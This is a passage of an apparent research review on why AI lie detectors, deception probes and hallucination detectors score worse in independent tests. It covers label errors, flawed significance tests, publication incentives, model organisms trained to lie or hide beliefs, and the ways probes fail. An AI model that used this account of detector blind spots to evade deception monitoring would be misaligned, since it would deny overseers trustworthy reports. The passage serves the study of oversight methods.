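| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first. The study's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, calculated by dividing the decrease by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%.

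Switching to the judge's labels lowered AUROC for all six detectors on Mistral, by between 0.05 and 0.17 when averaged over three datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six scored slightly or moderately higher after the switch.

Random labelling errors would pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5. On Mistral, ROUGE's errors moved it further from 0.5, so they must have tended to agree with the detectors. Answer length is probably the reason. Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length on Mistral, and ROUGE scores are lower for long answers, so Eigenscore would score well for flagging long answers even when they were correct. Repeating the same content four times in Mistral's answers had a similar effect, raising an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

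Length is also a real sign of error, because wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. When the models had seen five example answers, the average length of ten replies detected Mistral's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.713. Of the five detectors compared, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. On Llama, average length reached 0.721, and four of the five detectors beat it.

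The judge makes mistakes too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and found that only 74% of those the judge had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. The judge's labels are a better standard than ROUGE's, but the lower AUROCs based on them are still inexact. Faithfulness metrics have a similar problem, except that here people can check the answers.

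### Significance tests on overlapping data

A team whose method slightly outperforms a baseline may run a significance test to see whether chance could explain the difference. The usual tests are unreliable when the results come from cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into ten parts, train both methods on nine, and test them on the tenth, repeating this until every part has served as the test set. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average of the ten differences in performance is further from zero than chance would plausibly explain.

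The t-test assumes that the ten differences in score from ten-fold cross-validation are independent, but any two of the training sets share eight of their nine folds. If some unusual training examples help the new method, they help it in nearly every round. The ten differences then vary less than they would across ten independent experiments, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence.

The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between the differences. For K folds, the variance of their average is larger than the test assumes by this factor:

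[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)

If the differences between two methods' scores on ten cross-validation folds have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, a paired t-test underestimates the variance of the mean difference by a factor of 2.1. If the differences are also normally distributed, the test's false positive rate is about 15% instead of the intended 5%.

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) searched prominent journals for studies that had used cross-validation to compare predictive performance. Only 210 of them described a relevant test clearly enough to assess, and 204 of those (97%) had ignored the dependence between folds. This error was no less common in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code, which suggests that researchers did not know about it.

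Zeng and colleagues also measured how often the t-test gives false positives. They made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in each, chosen at random, so that models trained on the two copies should perform equally well on average. Across 420 such scenarios, the t-test showed a significant difference about 19% of the time. When they repeated the ten-fold procedure 30 times with new splits, as researchers often do to get steadier estimates, the rate rose to 77%.

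Repetition makes the problem worse because it reuses the same examples. Two equally good methods will almost always differ slightly on any one dataset. More repetitions measure that accidental difference more precisely, and the test counts each repetition as new data, so with enough of them it will nearly always show a statistically significant difference.

To avoid the error, Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data into two halves and cross-validating within each. The halves share no examples, so researchers can estimate the true variance and correlation from the results, but each model then trains on less data. An older alternative, the corrected resampled t-test, uses the full dataset but assumes a value for the correlation.

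Zeng and colleagues stress that the 97% does not mean that 97% of the findings are false. A large difference can remain significant under a valid test, and the performance estimates are still sound. Fold dependence could therefore explain why a lead of one or two points over a baseline disappears, but not why a lie detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 on new kinds of lie. The figure also comes from biomedicine, where researchers often run significance tests. Zeng and colleagues observe that people who develop machine-learning methods mostly compare average scores across datasets without any test, which leaves readers no way to tell a small real improvement from luck.

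## Are publication incentives to blame?

According to the incentive hypothesis, much of the later failure in independent comparisons happens because journals, conferences and employers reward new detectors that beat older ones. A researcher whose detector loses may have nothing to show for months of work. Researchers therefore keep trying variants, datasets and metrics while they are losing, stop once they are winning, and leave the losses unpublished. None of this requires dishonesty, since each extra attempt can feel like ordinary debugging.

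A mismatch between datasets could also make new methods do worse in later papers. But if publication incentives are to blame, we should see three things that a mismatch wouldn't predict. Part of a new method's lead should vanish even on fresh examples of the same kind, because that part was luck. Small studies should report the best results, because luck matters more in small samples. And many comparisons that the new method lost should have gone unpublished.

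### How many wins would be false?

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how often a claimed finding is true. The paper is about medical research, but the same calculation applies to new detectors. Let R be the number of proposed methods that are truly better than the baseline, divided by the number that are not. Let 1 − β be the power, the chance that a test detects a real improvement, and let α be the chance that a method that is no better wins anyway. Then:

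share of wins that are false = α / [(1 − β)R + α]

Suppose researchers propose 100 methods, of which 10 are truly better. If their tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, then on average 8 of the 10 better methods win, and so do 4.5 of the other 90. About 36% of the wins (4.5 of 12.5) are therefore false, even though every team tested its method once and reported the result honestly.

Now suppose each team may try up to n times and stops at its first win:

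share of wins that are false = [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

If a method is no better than its baseline and has a 5% chance of appearing better in any one comparison, it has a 23% chance of winning at least one of five independent comparisons (1 − 0.95⁵). A method that is better will almost always win at least one.

| What each team does | True wins | False wins | Share of wins that are false |
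|---|---|---|---|
| Tests once | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Tries up to twice | 9.6 | 8.8 | 48% |
| Tries up to five times | 10.0 | 20.4 | 67% |
| Tests once, but reports one loss in ten as a win | 8.2 | 13.1 | 61% |

Ioannidis derived the formula for n attempts by considering separate teams working on the same question, but the arithmetic is the same for one team that makes repeated attempts. The last row uses another of Ioannidis's formulas, which covers anything that turns a loss into a reported win, such as dropping an unfavorable dataset.

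The calculation assumes that the five tries are independent, as they would be if each used fresh data. Five variants scored on the same test set tend to win or lose together, so the number of false wins would usually fall between 4.5 and 20.4. The result also depends heavily on how many methods are truly better. If 50 of the 100 methods were better, only 6% of wins would be false with one try each, and 18% with five.

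Nobody has measured these inputs for safety detectors, so the percentages illustrate how repeated tries can do damage but don't measure the damage done. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) agrees that more claims are false than many people suspect, but calls the original proof partly circular because its model allows even good studies to provide only modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines the model's assumption that every hypothesis is either true or false. Under this assumption, the claim that a detector beats its baseline is true even if it raises AUROC by only 0.002, a gain few users would care about.

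The model also shows why a high failure rate in later tests is weak evidence of repeated tries. If each winner in the first row gets one independent test with the same power and error rate, 47% will fail it. Some of these failures will be false wins, and others will be real improvements that the second test missed. With five tries per team, 70% will fail. Failure rates in real fields can be much higher than either figure. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

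Leaving losses unpublished does harm when several teams test the same idea, though it doesn't change the share of wins that are false. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with a promising idea that doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results, the ninth wins by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins. If only the last two publish, readers see two successes and no failures.

### The same pairs of methods in later papers

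The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from bioinformatics. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) studied methods for cleaning raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that appeared together both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later paper by people who had invented neither. Because they followed the same pairs over time, general progress in the field can't explain a change in the results.

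| How often the newer method won | In the paper introducing it | In later, neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each paper once | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Counting separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. The newer methods won more often than they lost when neutral researchers tested them, so there was some progress, but much less than the inventors' papers suggested. The inventors did report some losses, with their own methods losing about one in six of the separate tests.

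Buchka and colleagues describe the study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected inventors to be optimistic about their own methods. They recorded which method performed better but not by how much, and they could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons came from the same papers or involved the same methods.

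The drop from 95% to 64% also has explanations other than incentives. In *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, Sauer (2025), who led the cross-design experiment under the name Nießl, notes that later researchers may be less skilled with a method or may test it in settings its inventors didn't intend. She argues that a proper test would have several neutral teams repeat each study, addressing the original question with as much experience of the methods as the inventors had. Such teams are hard to find because people who know a method well tend to favor it.

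In the OpenOOD results for near and far outliers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, five out-of-distribution detectors (energy, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, ReAct and ASH) beat the older softmax baseline in 9 of 20 comparisons. That is a lower rate than for the newer methods in bioinformatics. But this count is rough, because it covers only five of the benchmark's nearly 40 methods, and matching the Buchka study would also require counting how often each detector won in its own paper.

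### The missing losses

Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed papers published in seven journals from 2010 to 2012. None of the 43 papers on new methods reported that its new method lost. The survey also included 12 papers that only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner. The survey is less specific to bioinformatics than the Buchka study, since 26 of the 59 papers first selected came from two machine-learning journals.

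The absence of losses is weaker evidence than it seems that publication incentives are to blame. About a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was better in general, about a third that it was similarly accurate but had another advantage, such as speed, and the rest only that it performed about as well as its rivals. So these journals did publish papers that claimed no improvement. Researchers may also have sensibly abandoned some methods that performed worse. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more disappointing ideas than good ones, and that publishing them all would be impossible.

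The evidence that losses go unreported is stronger in the literature on solving fluid equations with machine learning, where weak baselines are common. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared a machine-learning method with a standard one. The machine-learning method won in 76, lost in four and had mixed or similar results in two. When they reran ten of the winning comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. They mostly chose highly cited papers, so the ten are not a random sample. Still, if standard methods are that competitive, researchers making fair comparisons should have found more than four losses.

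Three of the papers also reported the comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract, but the comparison with a stronger one only in the main text or appendix. A dataset mismatch can't explain that choice.

The prediction about small studies also has some support. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) examines why papers that apply machine learning to scientific questions tend to report lower accuracy when their samples are larger. More data should not make a properly trained model worse. The paper attributes the pattern to overfitting and publication bias, since estimates from small samples vary more and the high ones are more likely to be published. Small studies may also cover narrower groups of cases that are easier to classify, which would produce the same pattern without selective publication.

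Authors rarely say that they wrote up a method favourably to get it published, but Sauer found one case. The inventors of MBCdeg, which did badly in the cross-design experiment, explained in a later preprint that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". They removed the statement from the published version.

### One study, 288 rankings

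If incentives push authors towards favourable results, it matters how hard those results are to get. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), which forms part of Sauer's thesis, tested this on an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The researchers varied four choices that the original team had had to make:

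| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which of the 18 datasets to include | 9 |
| Which measure of accuracy to use | 2 |
| What to do when a method fails to produce a result | 4 |
| How to combine results across datasets | 4 |

Together these give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of the study. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more reached second place. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, came third in at least one version, although it uses no information about individual patients. Ten methods came last or joint last in at least one version.

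Only someone who meant to cheat would try all 288 versions, so the researchers also simulated a milder process. They started from the original study's choices, changed one at a time, and kept whichever option most helped a given method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes.

This shows that a favourable ranking was easy to get, but not how often researchers choose their tests to get one. They could do so without running extra tests, because an experienced researcher can often guess which dataset or metric will suit a method. Researchers who develop a lie detector have similar freedom, since they choose which layer and tokens it reads, where to set the threshold and which kinds of lie to test it on.

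This experiment, the Buchka study and the cross-design experiment all come from bioinformatics or biostatistics. They are the most direct evidence that new methods look better when their inventors test them, but none includes a safety detector, so applying their numbers to lie detectors or probes would be a guess.

### What machine-learning conferences reward

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which have grown quickly. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference. A post on the CSPaper forum gives 11,672 for 2025 and 4,955 for 2023. ICLR accepted 27% of the 2026 submissions, down from about 32% in 2025. NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, accepted 24.5% of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes that rate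 as consistent with earlier years.

Growth alone is weak evidence for the incentive hypothesis. In Ioannidis's model, doubling the number of proposed methods doubles both true and false wins, so the share of wins that are false stays the same. That share rises when more teams test the same idea and only the winners publish, which is why Ioannidis expected findings in "hotter" fields to be less reliable. Lie detection has become such a field, with 30 teams signing up for one contest in July 2026.

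In 2026 NeurIPS began to let authors submit a paper to its main track as a negative result. NeurIPS (2026) warns that the bar for significance and originality is high. Its reviewing guidelines require the result to be surprising, rest on deeper analysis and change how researchers see an important question, so an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough by itself. A team that showed why a celebrated probe doesn't work might qualify, but a team whose new probe failed to beat logistic regression probably wouldn't, because few people would be surprised.

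The new category therefore helps refutations more than it helps ordinary losses. Ioannidis noticed the same imbalance in medicine, where a negative result may become attractive to publish only after another team has reported a positive one. Most of the missing losses in the 100-method example are ordinary. However, the general reviewer guidelines state that evaluating existing methods can be as valuable as inventing one, so a comparison paper can be accepted without counting as a negative result.

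NeurIPS is also trying out an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes both confirmations and failures to reproduce a result. The journal *TMLR* must first accept the papers, and they don't appear in the conference's proceedings. Language researchers have a smaller venue, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, whose 2026 call invites papers on flawed metrics and invalid comparisons.

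In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a separate track for critiques of earlier papers. They describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a widely used one only because the new algorithm's inventors had tuned the older one badly. The researcher reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, explaining that the community would not value one. They also mention that a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has only 2% as many citations as the original.

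Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques. Several of them have also written critiques of the kind they want conferences to publish. Their examples show that some corrections stay out of the formal record, but not how many.

### The case against

A method's inventors would have an advantage over independent testers even if nobody cared which method won, because they know which settings matter, which inputs break the method and what a suspicious result looks like. This is a weaker explanation for the older lie detectors' poor results, because the AI Security Institute retrained and tuned those detectors for each model.

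Safety researchers also publish disappointing results about methods they had reason to promote. The two main studies that found no general advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes both had co-authors who helped build the autoencoders. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported the failure of their own fine-tuned lie detectors in their paper's title.

These cases show that the incentive to report wins is not overwhelming, but they are a biased sample because they exclude unpublished failures. Sparse autoencoders were also already popular, which made a negative result about them interesting. The institute's paper on its Did-You-Lie probe is a better counterexample because it both introduced the new detector and reported that it did much worse on trained liars.

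Luck and repeated tries seem too weak to explain the largest drops in lie detectors' scores. The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the stable ranking of ImageNet classifiers, whose developers had strong incentives to report a win.

Incentives could still matter a great deal by influencing which datasets and baselines researchers choose. A team under pressure to publish might stop looking for harder lies once its detector works, or tune its own probe for a week and the baseline for an hour. Incentives would then be the reason for the narrow datasets and weak baselines, rather than a separate cause of the drop. But a team with no such pressure might make the same choices because hard lies are difficult to collect and label. Finished papers don't show which kind of team wrote them, but a record of every dataset, baseline and variant the team tried, and when it stopped, might.

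## Could the independent comparisons be wrong instead?

When a detector fails an independent comparison, the fault may lie in the comparison. The testers may have labelled honest replies as lies, set up the detector badly, or tried it on cases its inventors never claimed it would work on. Labelling is especially hard for lie detectors, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and nobody can look up what a language model believes.

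### When is a false statement a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Without such examples, nobody can show that a detector works, or that it fails, on the deception that most worries safety researchers. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also helped invent the Apollo probe.

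Some apparent lies may be reflexes. A dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then runs outside to play, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, is also acting by reflex.

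Role-play raises a similar doubt. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess what job the writer of such prompts had, it often suggested AI safety researcher.

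A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once it was told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suspect that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its false answers were honest.

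These doubts also apply to the original papers, which used similar material. The insider-dealing scenario in the Apollo probe's tests tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha, so the model may have been playing a part there too. Weak labels can also inflate a detector's score. The Qwen experiment was modelled on a game in Liars' Bench in which a model misdescribes itself. Natarajan and colleagues report that a probe with the original Apollo instructions reached an AUROC of 0.984 on this game. If the game's prompts had changed what the model believed about itself, the benchmark would have counted false alarms as hits.

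Researchers can avoid judging a model's intentions by asking only whether it says something it believes to be false. Someone who had worked on two evaluations of lie detectors defended this approach in a reply to Google DeepMind's post about the paper, arguing that for many factual statements, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. But under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it could hardly fool anyone. EleutherAI quotes a reply that Liars' Bench counts as a lie, in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

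### What audits of the labels found

Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of model organisms that other teams had trained and released. They concluded that no family had enough evidence to test whether a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs. The teams behind three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Most teams had built their models to test auditing methods in general, so they had less reason to check for beliefs.

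The strongest evidence came from earlier models trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues gave these models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. One model trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. A Liars' Bench model trained to treat the user as male did so 49% of the time. The institute's own versions used the intended gender 60% of the time on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. Even a model with a firm belief might score below 100%, because it could complete some tasks without relying on gender.

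Many of the older organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when it describes itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model yes/no questions about hidden goals and similar traits. On 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the question set, it falsely answered that it had the trait. A detector that asks such a model whether it lied may fail because of this unreliability, even if the method would work on a model that describes itself more accurately.

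The institute also checked a Liars' Bench setting in which a model avoids the right answer to a hazardous question because the user seems dangerous. The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A checking model trained not to refuse requests flagged 20% of WMDP's questions as having a wrong official answer, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. After checking some questions by hand, Cooney and colleagues estimated that roughly a third of the test may be mislabelled.

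They then examined Llama 3.3 70B's replies in this setting. The checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. One likely reason for the gap is that a model's answers vary more on questions with doubtful official answers, and the benchmark can mislabel this variation as lying. But a wrong official answer doesn't always make the label wrong. If the model also believed the wrong answer and abandoned it only under pressure, its reply still contradicted its belief.

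A short calculation shows how much damage such errors could do. Let a be the share of "lies" that are really honest, b the share of "honest" replies that are really lies, and A the AUROC that the detector would get with correct labels. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If every disputed label is wrong, a is 0.34 and b is 0.13, so a perfect detector would score only 0.77. Random label errors could therefore make an excellent detector look mediocre, but not useless, because a measured AUROC of 0.5 still implies a true AUROC of 0.5. The probe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* fell to chance in this setting on Llama, so random label errors don't explain its failure.

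An independent comparison could be wrong if it counts refusals as lies. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this setting, since revised, on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt asked for a single letter and said that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have been refusing as far as the required format allowed. If most of the "lies" were disguised refusals, a detector that didn't flag them would be working correctly.

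In Anthropic's data on models' own lies, about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information. Hopkins and colleagues used the revised labels in their main experiments, but the error rate of those revised labels is unknown. One person checked GPT-5's verdicts on ten examples in most categories, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

Some of the responses still labelled as lies may not be lies. In one of the 12 settings, the researchers showed a model worked examples in which a star marked the right answer, then gave it a question with the star beside a wrong answer. The model chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues count this as a lie about its reasoning, but they acknowledge that the model may not know why it chose the answer, in which case it concealed nothing.

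The fine-tuned detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types, but they could have done so by learning what each setting looks like, so the score shows only that the labels were consistent. If half of the types weren't lies, the failure to transfer between types would be weak evidence about lie detection.

### Proving a belief takes a lie detector

To test a detector on a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity, because researchers can only use lies that one of their own methods has already detected.

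The independent testers kept only transcripts whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. A judge catches 54 of those 60 and none of the rest, while a probe catches half of each group. Over all 100 lies, the judge catches 54 and the probe catches 50, which is nearly equal. If the testers keep only the 60 revealing transcripts, the judge catches 90% and the probe still catches 50%.

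The filter makes the judge's lead hard to interpret, but it isn't a reason to discount the probe's failure. Testing only on lies that some method can expose should, if anything, make the test too easy, so a detector that fails on them seems unlikely to do better on well-hidden lies. However, a belief that is plain in a model's reasoning might still be hard to find in its activations.

Judges that read only the text have another advantage: they can answer many of the same questions as the suspect model. This is probably how they beat chance on EleutherAI's identical "I don't know" replies. In the trivia data behind that test, when either the judge or the suspect could not answer a question, the other also could not about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of about 23%. When models denied something about themselves, which left no outside fact to check, the judges performed at chance.

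This advantage probably helped the judges in Aletheia's Quest, where many of the lies were plain factual errors. It explains less of the judge's success in the institute's trivia test. That judge could presumably have checked most of the answers from its own knowledge, but it did poorly on models that don't write out their reasoning, so it seems to have relied mainly on the written reasoning of the other models.

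Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied lies that no researcher had planted. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects that their Chinese developer trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the truth. On 90 such questions, asking a model to classify its own replies detected false claims almost as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well with less compute.

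This is a good result for probes, but it may not carry over to secrets about the model itself, because Casademunt and colleagues labelled the replies by comparing them with a list of historical facts. A probe could therefore do well by detecting false statements rather than lies.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

A detector's inventors usually know it better than anyone who tests it later, so an independent test may fail because the testers built the detector badly. The institute's test offers a check on this because it also used the same setup to detect ordinary lies. On Qwen 3.5 27B, its Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on trivia lies, but only 0.50 when the same model, without fine-tuning, was hiding the user's gender. A badly built probe would probably have failed on both.

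The institute seems to have changed one detail. Natarajan and colleagues describe the Apollo method as training on every token of a statement except the last five, whereas Cooney and colleagues dropped the last five words and trained only on the five tokens before them. This probably made little difference, because the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance when Natarajan and colleagues varied it across 2,000 probes.

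The instructions used to train a probe can greatly change its score. On one part of MASK, a probe trained with the default Apollo instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. A tester who tried only the default would have reported a result worse than chance. But the default is what the inventors published, and Natarajan and colleagues found the better instructions by trying many on that same dataset and picking the best.

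Testers often retrain a probe for each model or prompt, which seems fairer than reusing an old one but can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game in which a model should tell an ally whether a secret number is 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. If it tracks the required answer, it will get the true answer backwards in every conversation with a rival.

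The study tried 14 versions of the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe, trained on another version and reused without retraining, never fell below 0.875. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had scored perfectly on conversations with allies.

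Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for every model organism. Their Apollo probe was trained on both honest and deceptive instructions and still distinguished the organisms' lies from honest answers better than chance, so its scores probably weren't reversed in this way. Still, running the original model's probe unchanged on the fine-tuned version would have been an easy check.

### What the inventors had claimed

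Readers may have expected more of the Apollo probe than its inventors did. The inventors had warned that it wasn't a robust defence and that its threshold was unstable, so later tests that found missed lies or badly placed thresholds confirmed limits already stated in the original paper. Two of the paper's four authors later co-wrote critical work. Chughtai worked with Smith and Nanda, and Stefan Heimersheim worked with Parrack and Attubato on a 2025 study. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the 2025 study found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

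Pacchiardi and colleagues made broader claims for their classifier, but Cooney and colleagues note that the original work didn't find an effective way to set a threshold. The classifier's chance-level balanced accuracy on trained liars is therefore partly due to a problem its inventors hadn't claimed to solve. Its AUROC on those liars, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is a fairer test of their claim and is still poor.

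Inventors who make modest claims can't fairly be accused of overselling, but modest claims don't make a detector more useful. A company that wants to catch a model hiding a goal needs to know whether the detector works on hidden goals, regardless of what the original paper claimed.

### Which negative results survive?

| Negative result | Main objection | Does the result survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search can find features other than a model's beliefs | None about labels, since it rests on a proof and on words the testers added themselves | Yes |
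| The Apollo probe caught 73.2% of role-played lies, not 96% | Role-play may not be lying, but both figures use the same labels | Yes |
| Two older detectors did poorly on a model told to hide the user's gender | The model was following an order | Yes, for this kind of secret |
| The same detectors did poorly on the institute's trained liars | The evidence of belief is incomplete | Mostly |
| Fine-tuned detectors didn't transfer to new types of lie | Some types may not be lies | Partly |
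| Detectors were near chance on older trained liars | There is little evidence that the models believed otherwise | No |
| Probes lost to judges | The choice of transcripts and shared knowledge favoured the judges | Not as a fair ranking |

The gender secret is the best test of the two older detectors. The prompt states the user's gender, so there is less doubt about what information the model has when it denies knowing it. The Apollo probe was trained on examples where the model was told to deceive, so its poor result can't be explained by saying the model was only following an order. The Did-You-Lie probe also did well on the same denials, so the model's activations did contain a usable signal.

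The failure of fine-tuned detectors to transfer is harder to judge because the labels for some categories of lie are doubtful. Other labels are fairly secure, such as those for models that state a fact when asked neutrally, contradict it under pressure and repeat the falsehood when challenged. A new test restricted to lies like these would show whether the detectors fail to generalise or the doubtful categories caused the drop in performance.

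The objection about belief applies mostly to lie detection. The text of a prompt shows whether it asks for help with a crime, and a photo shows whether it contains a new kind of object. The negative results for malicious-prompt probes and image detectors are therefore based on more reliable labels. Unequal effort could still explain some of these results, such as ReAct's poor performance in one of two image benchmarks that chose its settings differently.

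## Which reporting norms would lower the false-discovery rate?

In the example of 100 proposed methods, 10 were better than the baseline, and teams that could try up to five times reported 10 real improvements and about 20 false ones. Suppose an independent team tests each reported improvement once on fresh data, with an 80% chance of confirming a real one and a 5% chance of confirming a false one. About 8 real improvements and 1 false one would pass, so the share of false improvements would drop from 67% to about 11%.

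A checklist alone can't do as much, because it can only change how a method's inventors behave. At best, every team would test its method once and report the result.

| Procedure | True wins left | False wins left | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five tries | 10.0 | 20.4 | 67% |
| A checklist cuts this to two tries | 9.6 | 8.8 | 48% |
| A checklist cuts this to one try | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% |
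| Up to five tries, then one replication | 8.0 | 1.0 | 11% |
| One try, then one replication | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

Even in this example, replication discards two of the ten real improvements and requires about 30 extra tests.

The calculation also assumes that the second test can expose whatever made the false wins look real. Suppose half of the 20 false wins come from a shortcut in the dataset, and the second team reuses that dataset. Those ten methods will all win again, so the second test will confirm 8 real wins and about 10.5 false ones, making 57% of the confirmed wins false. The second team usually needs new data to find a shortcut, although rerunning the original code on the original data can reveal a bug.

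### Harder test data

A team with data on several kinds of lie can train its detector on all but one kind, test it on the kind left out, and repeat this for each kind. This exposes detectors that work only on the kinds of lie they were trained on, or that rely on cues that merely identify a dataset. The method revealed performance drops in Fomin's malicious-prompt probes and Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors that an ordinary test would have hidden. However, nobody has shown that a field makes fewer false claims after adopting it.

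The test adds one training run per category, which is trivial for a linear probe, but collecting the categories takes more work. A team can make the test too easy by leaving out of training a category that closely resembles one it kept, so it should report the result for the worst category along with the average.

A same-source control removes shortcuts more directly. Researchers take the cases a detector should flag and the cases it should ignore from the same source, so the detector can't use the source to tell them apart. Lin and colleagues used this control to discover that their sandbagging probes had learned to recognise the writer.

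Such a control can take little work. EleutherAI built its test with identical "I don't know" replies by asking Gemma several hundred trivia questions five times each and keeping 120 of the questions. Image controls can take longer. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours sorting categories by eye.

### Equal effort for the baseline

Giving every method the same tuning budget removes the part of a new method's lead that comes from tuning it more carefully than the baselines. The best evidence for this norm is still Musgrave and colleagues' study of metric learning, in which equal treatment nearly erased the reported gains.

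Reviewers can't be relied on to spot a weak comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper on training models privately that won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. Carlini and colleagues later argued that its method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and was worse than a standard method.

Tuning five baselines as thoroughly as the new method takes about six times as much computing as tuning the new method alone. This hardly matters for probes, but it could be too expensive for fine-tuned language models. A team that can't afford it could instead give its own method fewer tuning tries, to match the baselines. The quiver-of-arrows test is also useful because it measures whether the new method improves on the options a user already has.

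### Choosing the metric and threshold in advance

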